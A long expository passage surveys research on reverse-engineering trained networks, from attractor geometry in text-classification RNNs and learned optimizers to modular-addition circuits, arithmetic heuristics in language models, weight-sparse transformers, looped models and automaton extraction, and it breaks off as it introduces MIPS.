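A recurrent network needs to keep only one number to sort texts into two classes. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied networks that sort texts into three or more. The hidden states of a three-class network filled out a triangle. The researchers had expected a cube, because they thought the network would keep three scores.

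The network's final layer turns scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So only the differences between scores matter, and N scores have N−1 independent differences. The corresponding shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

Aitken and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with one "evidence" word for each class and one neutral word. The correct class was the one whose evidence word occurred most often. In a network trained on three classes, more than 97% of the variation in the hidden state lay in a plane. Each evidence word pushed the state towards its own corner of a triangle in that plane, by about the same amount wherever the state was, and the neutral word barely moved it. Reading one evidence word for each class would therefore return the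 state roughly to where it began. With N classes, for N up to ten, N−1 dimensions always held more than 95% of the variation.

Networks trained on real news articles and encyclopedia entries produced the same shapes, though less symmetrical ones. A word like "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner. The eigenvalues were consistent with these shapes, since networks had two directions that retained information for a long time when there were three classes, and three when there were four. Each state in the triangle was a slow point, so the network's state barely changed while it read words unrelated to the topic.

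Networks trained to predict ratings of one to five stars didn't follow this pattern. They used a plane, whereas five exclusive classes could need up to four dimensions, and one might expect ratings that run from bad to good to need only a line, as in the two-class case. One direction in the plane corresponded roughly to how positive a word is and the other to how strong it is. The networks could therefore distinguish "horrible" from several repetitions of "poor", and count "okay" as evidence for three stars instead of as no evidence. When Aitken and colleagues trained networks on an artificial language whose words varied only in positivity, the networks didn't match those trained on real reviews. They matched when each word also had a separate intensity.

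When labels can occur together, as admiration and approval can in a text, a network has to keep an independent score for each. With two such labels, the slow points filled out a square, and Aitken and colleagues expect an N-dimensional hypercube for N labels. On the real emotion data, the networks matched the artificial case only after the researchers balanced the number of examples of each label.

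Most usefully, the attractor's shape can be predicted without examining the network. Aitken and colleagues made a table of how often each word occurs in each class and used a standard matrix decomposition to find its effective number of dimensions. The table has two dimensions for three news topics and two for ratings of one to five stars, the same as the trained networks. This agreement is hard to dismiss as a pattern that the analyst read into the activations. The prediction doesn't always hold, because the number of dimensions also depends on the training settings. Strong regularization, a penalty on large weights, can leave the attractor with fewer dimensions than the table predicts, and weak regularization can leave it with more.

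### Optimizers that train other networks

An optimizer is the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights during training. The simplest rule subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient, and that multiple is the learning rate. A common improvement, momentum, keeps a velocity v for each weight and updates it by

v(k+1) = β v(k) + g(k)

where g is the gradient and β is usually a little below 1. The weight then moves according to v, so recent gradients go on having an effect for a while.

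A learned optimizer replaces the standard update rule with a recurrent network. Each weight gets its own copy of the network, with a separate hidden state, which takes only that weight's gradient as input and outputs the change to make to the weight. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained such networks on four kinds of problem: linear regression, a two-variable test function with a curved valley (the Rosenbrock function), a small classifier with 8,577 weights, and a digit recognizer with 82,250. They trained the optimizers to minimize the average loss over a whole run, and on that measure the optimizers beat carefully tuned versions of three standard rules, momentum, RMSProp and Adam, on all four problems.

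This is a better test of reverse engineering than sentiment classification, since nobody knew beforehand whether the networks had combined old tricks or found new ones. Fixed-point analysis gave a clear answer for momentum. With the gradient set to zero, the optimizers' hidden states converged to fixed points, often to only one. Near such a point, the amount stored along each eigenvector j of the Jacobian follows

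vⱼ(k+1) = βⱼ vⱼ(k) + αⱼ g(k) + constant

This is the momentum rule again, with the size of the eigenvalue as β and a separate learning rate α for each direction.

A network with many units could in principle mix many such velocities, but the optimizer trained on the Rosenbrock function relied on one. Moving its hidden state along the corresponding direction shifted its output up or down by the same amount for every gradient, as a change in velocity does in ordinary momentum. In some of the other learned optimizers, the eigenvalue exactly equaled the β that a separate search had found to be best for momentum, and these optimizers performed exactly as well as momentum. Because the two values came from such different procedures, their agreement is strong evidence that the networks had learned momentum.

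To find the other tricks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the hidden state fixed, varied the gradient, and plotted the resulting change in the weight. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum moves the line up or down. Gradient clipping, which stops a very large gradient from causing a very large change, flattens the line at both ends. RMSProp changes the slope as training goes on.

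The learned optimizers' curves were straight in the middle and flat at the ends, so the optimizers clip gradients, though more gently than a hard cut-off. How much they clip depends on the problem. On the Rosenbrock function, most gradients fell in the straight part, but a small share were large enough to reach the flat part. The slope in the middle also varied with the hidden state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that changes of this kind let the optimizers follow a learning-rate schedule during training and adapt the learning rate to earlier gradients.

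Such a plot is easy to read because it has one input and one output, however many units lie between them. The momentum result depends on the state being near a fixed point, which holds late in a run but not necessarily at the start. An analyst with a list of known tricks will also spot those more easily than a new one. A good test of the list is whether a short formula made from it can do the network's job, as discussed in the section on designed replacements.

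### Shrinking a network until it is readable

In all these cases the researchers analysed the network they had trained. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) instead looks for the simplest network that can still do the task.

AutoHebb networks are feedforward, but some of their weights are plastic, meaning they keep changing while the network is in use. After each trial, every plastic weight changes in proportion to the product of a signal m and the activities of the two units it connects. A small control network computes m from the main network's activity and whether the last answer was right. The plastic weights carry information from one trial to the next, much as a hidden state does in a recurrent network. Gradient training sets all the other weights beforehand, over up to 100,000 practice episodes.

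One of Levine and colleagues' tasks is to infer a ranking. Each episode has eight new items, A to H, each a random list of a hundred +1s and −1s. The network sees pairs of neighbours, such as A and B, and after each answer receives feedback on whether it chose the higher-ranked item. It then has to compare items that have never appeared together, such as B and E. The scores leave out pairs that contain A or H, because A always ranks higher and H always ranks lower. On the remaining pairs, networks with one control signal were right 90% of the time and networks with two were right 99%. Levine and colleagues analysed only the networks with one signal.

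Their procedure has four steps:

1. Retrain the network with fewer and fewer parts (layers, sets of plastic weights and so on) and keep the simplest version that still does the task.
2. Record its weights, its activity and its control signal in different situations.
3. Replace whatever looks nearly regular with something exactly regular, and check that the network still works.
4. Write out what the simplified network computes, and reduce it to an algorithm.

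For ranking, Levine and colleagues removed every hidden layer in the first step. The fixed weights for the first item were roughly the negatives of those for the second, so in the third step they set the weights to +1 and −1. The control signal depended mainly on whether the answer was right, so they set it to zero after a right answer and to a fixed negative value after a wrong one.

What remains is short enough to state in full. Every item has a score, and the network compares two items by subtracting one score from the other. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, and the difference between the scores was ρ, the first item's score changes by −ηρ and the second's by +ηρ, where η sets the size of the correction. (Strictly, each item has one score for appearing first and another for appearing second, but on average the two agree.)

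Suppose the first item should rank higher, but the scores are 0.02 and 0.05. Then ρ is −0.03. With η = 0.7, a value that works for eight items, the scores become 0.041 and 0.029, which is the right order. Because all the scores lie on one scale, putting neighbouring items in the right order also orders every other pair correctly, so the network needs no separate inference step.

This algorithm is simple enough that Levine and colleagues could prove its plastic weights converge whenever some set of weights can order the training pairs and η is not too large. In simulations, the simplified network could learn about 1.25 times as many items as there are numbers in each item's list, which would be about 125 items for lists of a hundred numbers.

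However, the proofs apply to the simplified network, which, unlike the full-size ones, stops learning from a pair as soon as it gets the pair right. When Levine and colleagues repeatedly showed a full-size network the same pair, the control signal took about 20 repetitions to die away. They acknowledge that the original control network may behave in ways that their idealization leaves out.

A second task shows why the first step matters. The network learns two separate rankings, A to D and E to H, and then sees only that D ranks above E. It should then rank B above G. The algorithm above can't do this, because it changes only the scores of the two items shown. Full-size networks with one control signal got 92% of such comparisons right, although their training never included linking lists, so they must have been doing more than this algorithm does.

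The simplest network that succeeded had one hidden layer and two sets of plastic weights. One set associates each item with the items that appeared alongside it earlier, and the other stores what the network has learned about the items' ranks. When the network gets D and E wrong, the associations spread the correction to the other items in both lists, so one list moves past the other as a block. Levine and colleagues prove that a single correction is enough if the network has already learned both lists well, the items are not too similar and the learning rates fall within a certain range. They haven't proved that a network with one set of plastic weights couldn't do the same in some other way.

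Retraining is also the procedure's weak point. The smallest network that can do a task might not use the same algorithm as the original network, and we saw in the previous section that joint training with a linear system changed how a network stored its memories. Levine and colleagues found opposite weights for the two items in every network they trained, which is some evidence that retraining preserves the subtraction, but little evidence that it preserves the rule for updating the scores. This hardly matters to someone who wants a new learning algorithm, but for someone who wants to know what a particular network will do, the extracted algorithm is a hypothesis that still needs testing on that network.

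### Few dimensions and short solutions

These networks could be interpreted partly because they used far fewer dimensions than they had. An LSTM with a large hidden state kept one main score, a topic classifier kept one fewer score than there were topics, and an optimizer kept one velocity for each weight it trained. In each case the remaining directions either decayed quickly or had a small, separate function, as the modifier plane did. Training produced this low dimensionality. Before training, the sentiment networks' hidden states spread over many more dimensions on the same reviews.

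The tasks also have short solutions, and people already knew one for most of them. Word counting and momentum are decades old, so the researchers could recognize them in the networks. These examples don't show that every trained recurrent network learns an algorithm that can be written in a few lines. Aitken and colleagues point out that adding up evidence can't be the whole solution to translation or next-word prediction, though it may be part of it.

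The algorithm a network learns can be hard to extract even when the task is small. Levine and colleagues also trained their networks to infer groups, so that if A belongs with B and B with C, then A belongs with C. The networks with one control signal did this with about 95% accuracy, slightly better than on ranking. Levine and colleagues give algorithms for ranking and for linking lists, but none for grouping.

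## Reading algorithms from the circuits of transformers

In transformers, researchers usually trace circuits instead of looking for fixed points. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, in which a sum that reaches a number p starts again from 0. If p is 7, then 3 + 5 gives 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Given two numbers and an equals sign, it output a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

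### Adding angles

The network represents each number as an angle. Its embedding weights turn a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times that the numbers go round the circle before returning to the start. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two angles according to the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

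sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the sum comes out modulo p without a separate step. Finally, each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. The last step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store.

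Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1. The angles are about 154° and 257°, with cosines −0.901 and −0.223 and sines 0.434 and −0.975. The identities give a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782 for the sum. These belong to an angle of 51°, which is the position of the number 1, and the scores peak there:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

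In principle, one frequency is enough, but with p = 113 and k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998 to its 1, and a little noise could put one of them ahead. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. All five cosines peak at the right answer but differ elsewhere. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

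### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and measures the strength of each. The weights from the MLP to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained more than 90% of the variance in the MLP's activations.

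Even a fit this close could miss something the network relies on, so they also changed the network and measured its loss, the error that training minimizes. Before the changes, the loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the neurons with fitted formulas, each using one frequency | Rises 3% |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that match the identities | Falls 77% |
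| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | Falls 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | Falls 50% |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | Rises to 5.27 |

A loss of 5.27 is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability, so the ten directions are necessary. The falls in loss are more informative, because they show that whatever lies outside the five frequencies does not improve the network's predictions. If the network also used a second method, removing everything outside those frequencies should have raised the loss.

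The network started by memorizing. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others, and it generalized only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, quite suddenly, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues took networks from different stages of training and removed the five frequencies from their logits. From about 1,400 passes onwards, the removal increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was already replacing memorized answers with trigonometry. The test loss stayed flat while this circuit grew, until about 9,400 passes, when weight decay, a pressure in training towards smaller weights, began to clear away the memorized answers.

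### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Clock. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, and fixed the attention in some of them so that both numbers always counted equally. These networks also placed numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but followed a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza.

The Pizza averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

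midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite when the first factor is negative. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum in both cases. For 3 and 5 with p = 7, the midpoint is (−0.562, −0.271), at an angle of 205.7°. Twice that is about 411°, or 51° after subtracting a full turn, which is again the position of 1.

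The Clock has to multiply one input by the other, and attention can help with this because a head multiplies what it extracts by a weight that depends on the input. With constant attention, that route is closed. But the Pizza can double an angle using only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ReLUs produce absolute values easily. The resulting score is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

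The first factor, which the Clock doesn't have, makes the Pizza weak on numbers nearly opposite each other. With p = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 0 + 1 but only 0.22 for 0 + 3. Using several circles with different frequencies compensates for this, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing all but one of a network's circles. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. The formula explained 99% of the variance in the reduced network's outputs, whereas the Clock's formula explained 75%. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy was 91.4% and the Clock network's was 100%.

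They then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention became Clocks and those with mostly constant attention became Pizzas, with a sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more learned attention to become Clocks. Some networks near the boundary may have used both algorithms.

Many networks did not clearly use either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Among transformers that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later work. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have used untidy versions of the Clock or Pizza. Even so, many transformers trained on this task may not use the best-understood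 algorithm found in a transformer.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies such variants. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Both put numbers on circles and favour the c that maximises cos(w(a+b−c)), but only a more detailed description predicts which sums a Pizza network will perform worse on. The circles also occur outside transformers trained on symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

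### A helix for numbers

A language model learns addition while learning to predict text, so it may be less likely to develop a neat circuit for addition than a network trained on nothing else. Ordinary sums also don't wrap around at p. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circles in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

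"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that nine quantities describe a number a well inside the models it studied: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and combining a circle with the straight line given by a makes a helix. The circles with short periods encode facts such as whether the number is even and what its last digit is, while the line encodes its rough size.

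Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. They changed the first number in a sum, then patched in the real activation for the original number, which raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. Patching in the fitted helix instead raised it by up to 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by at most 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

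They propose that GPT-J then runs a version of the Clock:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits for the answer.

Consistent with this division, the neurons' inputs depend mainly on a and b separately in the earlier group of MLPs, and mainly on a + b in the later group. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the second step works, and they note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated the corresponding computation either. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities, which involve multiplying, but the Pizza algorithm shows that a network can get from two circles to a third without multiplying. The evidence that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm is therefore good for the algorithm's variables but weaker for the rule that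 connects them.

The helix is also less useful outside addition and subtraction. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions restored more of the answer than the helix did.

### Two paths to one sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model adds 36 and 59. According to a press account that the forum user Lojcs reposted, it works along two paths at once. One path adds approximate values to get roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

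Neither path is enough alone, because the approximate one doesn't determine the last digit and the exact one can't distinguish 95 from 85 or 105. Together they need much less precision than a single path would, since an estimate that is off by three still leads to the right answer.

The interpretability company Goodfire describes a similar division in *A geometric calculator*. A language model that has to add 6 and 8 solves several small modular sums in parallel, on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 5, for example, adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4. These three circles determine only the last digit, so the model also needs a circle with a longer period or a rough estimate of size to tell 14 from 4. Goodfire tested the circles by pushing activations along them, but the pushes were many times larger than any that occur naturally, so it is less certain that the model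 relies on the circles in normal use.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) doubt that language models have an algorithm for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with Llama3-8B as their main example.

They first used activation patching to find the important components, a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. When they replaced every other component's output with its average, the correct answer kept 96% of its normalized logit. Within the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

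Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it raises the logit of 158, along with those of many wrong answers. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of some answers, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit because it receives more of these increases, or larger ones. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind, but it required an overlap of only 60% between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts that the rule covered.

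Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts to which the rule applied, and fell less on other prompts. In a second test, they picked a prompt and switched off neurons from the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. They could therefore use the numbers in a sum to predict which neurons it depends on.

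They also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons contributed less in total to the right answer. Such errors happen when many small contributions add up to slightly too little, so there is no faulty step for an engineer to repair.

### How far the accounts conflict

These accounts mostly agree about single neurons. A neuron that is active whenever a number is even fits one of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and it also has the pattern expected of a neuron connected to the circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most common periods in GPT-J's important neurons were 2, 5, 10 and 100. The neurons that favour a range of answers resemble the approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even the Clock ends by adding up cosines that each favour many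 wrong answers.

The accounts differ on what happens between the operands and the answer. In the Clock, the model first computes the sum as an intermediate variable, which later layers use. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this step, because each neuron can respond directly to the two numbers and contribute to the answer on its own. For GPT-J, the evidence favours an intermediate sum, since its later neurons respond mainly to a + b. The helix for a + b had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, and Nikankin and colleagues' main example was the closely related Llama3-8B. Each account may be correct for the model its paper examined most closely.

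Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model combines, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Their remaining disagreement matters a great deal for editing a model, because an editor can overwrite a sum held in one place but has no single place to overwrite a rule spread over thousands of neurons.

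None of these models adds as reliably as a written procedure would, even on numbers below 100. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer that does better. It adds numbers of many digits with no known failures, and they verified its whole algorithm, including edge cases. Their network receives each digit separately, but GPT-J and the Llama models receive a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so they can't carry from column to column as people do. The findings about GPT-J and the Llama models may therefore not apply to models that split numbers into digits, which must use other methods, or to much larger models.

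### Superposition

In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons each dealt mainly with one frequency. But a neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. Here a feature is anything the network represents, such as "this text is in French".

For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and must represent three features. It can give them directions 120° apart. To measure the first feature, a later neuron projects the activation onto the first direction. This gives 1 if only the first feature is present and −0.5 if only the second is, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together. When the first two are both present, the measurement of the first drops to 0.5.

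Using each neuron for many features saves the network space but makes its circuits much harder to trace. Removing a neuron to test a hypothesis about addition may also impair the model's French. The weights are no easier to interpret, because a single weight can do something different in each of many circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues deal with superposition by building a second model, with 30 million features trained to reproduce the outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs while only a few are active at a time. They then trace which features affect which others on a given prompt. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the output changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence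 that the model uses the state as an intermediate variable, because changing the state changed the answer to the new state's capital.

The replacement model doesn't match the original model's activations exactly, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are their successes.

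### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network that is much less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

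OpenAI researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task.

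One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. It has twelve nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. About nine layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

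Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages, over all the text so far, a signal that marks opening brackets, and a second head checks whether that average exceeds a threshold. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give 0.2, but among 40 they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did, even with all its other components in place. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

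This is a better test than pruning, because the extracted algorithm predicted errors on inputs that nobody had used to find it. The dense models also failed, which suggests that they may average too, though a different circuit could produce the same error.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

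Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a model of a given size sparser also made it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied have billions of weights. Gao and colleagues also needed about a day to work through each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

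They also tried to use a sparse model to help understand an existing dense one, since people are unlikely to replace large models with sparse ones. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They describe the results as preliminary.

### Transformers that loop

Some newer language models pass their activations through the same block of layers several times before producing each word. This adds computation without adding weights. It also makes the models recurrent, with the block as the update rule and the activations for the whole text as the state, so researchers can again look for fixed points.

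In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 loops, treated the last state as an approximate fixed point, and measured how far earlier states were from it. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to loop settled quickly, but Ouro's kept drifting.

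At a fixed point of the whole block, the state still moves within each loop. Suppose the block consists of layers B₁, B₂ and B₃, and the state X satisfies

B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X

After the first layer the state is B₁(X), which may be quite different from X. Applying B₂, B₃ and B₁ to it gives B₁(X) again, so it is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and the state cycles through them in a closed orbit. As the states settle, so do the attention patterns, and each head does nearly the same thing in every loop. Blayney and colleagues found that only a few tokens end up in other kinds of motion.

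Whether a model settles depends heavily on its design. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama receive the original input again at the start of every loop. In experiments with untrained networks, every design was unstable without this repeated input, and most became stable with it. The eigenvalues help to explain why. Write the update as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + R

where e is the input and R stands for the nonlinear part. If R is ignored, the state converges only when the largest eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below 1. Without repeated input, A leaves the state as it is, so all its eigenvalues are exactly 1, the marginal case from the section on fixed points. In the converted Llama the largest magnitude was 0.48, so old displacements would eventually shrink by about half in each loop. This analysis doesn't cover Huginn or Ouro, which rescale their activations in a way that the equation leaves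 out.

In the 3-bit flip-flop, each fixed point was a memory. A looped transformer with repeated input keeps the whole text available and mostly has to reach a state that suits that text, so its fixed point is closer to a result than to a memory. Finding the fixed point doesn't reveal the procedure that leads there. Blayney and colleagues learned something fairly coarse about that procedure. Within each loop, most of the models go through the same sequence of stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, such as mixing information between positions and then refining the prediction.

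Stability predicts how a model behaves when it runs for more loops than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues found that the stages stay the same in stable models but drift in unstable ones, where the extra loops don't help.

Developers still disagree about whether looped models should settle into a fixed point, where further loops no longer change the state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) argues that they should, because fixed points save memory. While generating text, a transformer stores data about earlier words for its attention heads to use, and a looped model normally stores a separate copy for each loop. Once the state has settled, several loops can share one copy. In models trained to have suitable fixed points, sharing cut this storage to a third at five loops, and average scores stayed within 0.4 points of those without sharing. A model with 1.6 billion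 parameters that was always trained with the same number of loops had no such fixed points, and sharing reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 50.6% to 21.2%.

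## Turning a trained network into executable code

The researchers in the last two sections mostly worked out algorithms by hand and wrote them as formulas. Code is harder to produce because it must specify every step, but anyone can run it on new inputs, compare its answers with the network's, and sometimes prove it correct.

Since the 1990s, researchers have extracted a simple kind of program, the finite-state automaton, from recurrent networks that read symbols. An automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. The toggle for parity is an automaton with two states.

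### Automata from questions and counterexamples

One way to extract an automaton from a recurrent network is to divide the space of hidden states into boxes and treat each box as a state. With 50 hidden units, cutting each coordinate just once gives 2⁵⁰ boxes. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this method on their networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

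Their own method uses L*, which Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether the network accepts a particular string, and running the network gives the answer. The second, an equivalence query, is whether a proposed automaton is right. If it isn't, L* needs a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

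Suppose a network accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. L* first queries it on the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts only the string 1, so the automaton needs at least two states, one for the empty string and one for 1. L* then queries 10, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. These results complete the table, in which a 0 keeps the state and a 1 switches it. After these five membership queries, L* proposes the two-state automaton that the table describes.

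The equivalence query is the hard part, because nobody can check infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate it by building a second, rougher automaton from the hidden states and comparing the two:

1. Treat all hidden states as a single region.
2. Run the network on longer and longer strings while following the same strings through the proposed automaton. Record which of the automaton's states goes with each region.
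3. If the network and the automaton disagree on a string, give it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one region goes with two different states of the automaton, find an ending that the automaton treats differently from those two states. Add it to the strings that led to the region and run the network on the results. If the network contradicts the automaton, that is a counterexample. If it doesn't, the region was too coarse, so split it.
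5. Stop when the two automata agree or time runs out.

After the first split, which is deliberately aggressive, each split adds only one region. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, so it adds a state only when the network's behaviour on some actual input requires one.

The method works well on networks that have learned a simple language properly. For each of seven standard test languages, it recovered the right automaton in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and for 36 of them the method extracted exactly the language the network was trained on.

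The method also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognize simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the method couldn't extract a usable automaton from the same network in 400 seconds. The last automaton it completed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data. L* doesn't tolerate noise, so it adds states to account for a network's odd mistakes.

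Finite automata cannot recognize some languages. Balanced brackets nested to any depth, for example, would require a separate state for every depth. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a network trained on brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each counterexample raised the depth the automaton could handle by one, until it reached 8. When they searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automaton reached a depth of only 2.

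Even an automaton that matches the network on every input may not describe its internal steps. The method uses hidden states only to look for counterexamples, and the smallest automaton for a language is the same whatever procedure the network runs, as we saw with the toggle.

### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

MIPS, a program by Michaud and colleagues, turns small recurrent networks into Python code in four stages. It reads the code's variables from the networks' hidden states.

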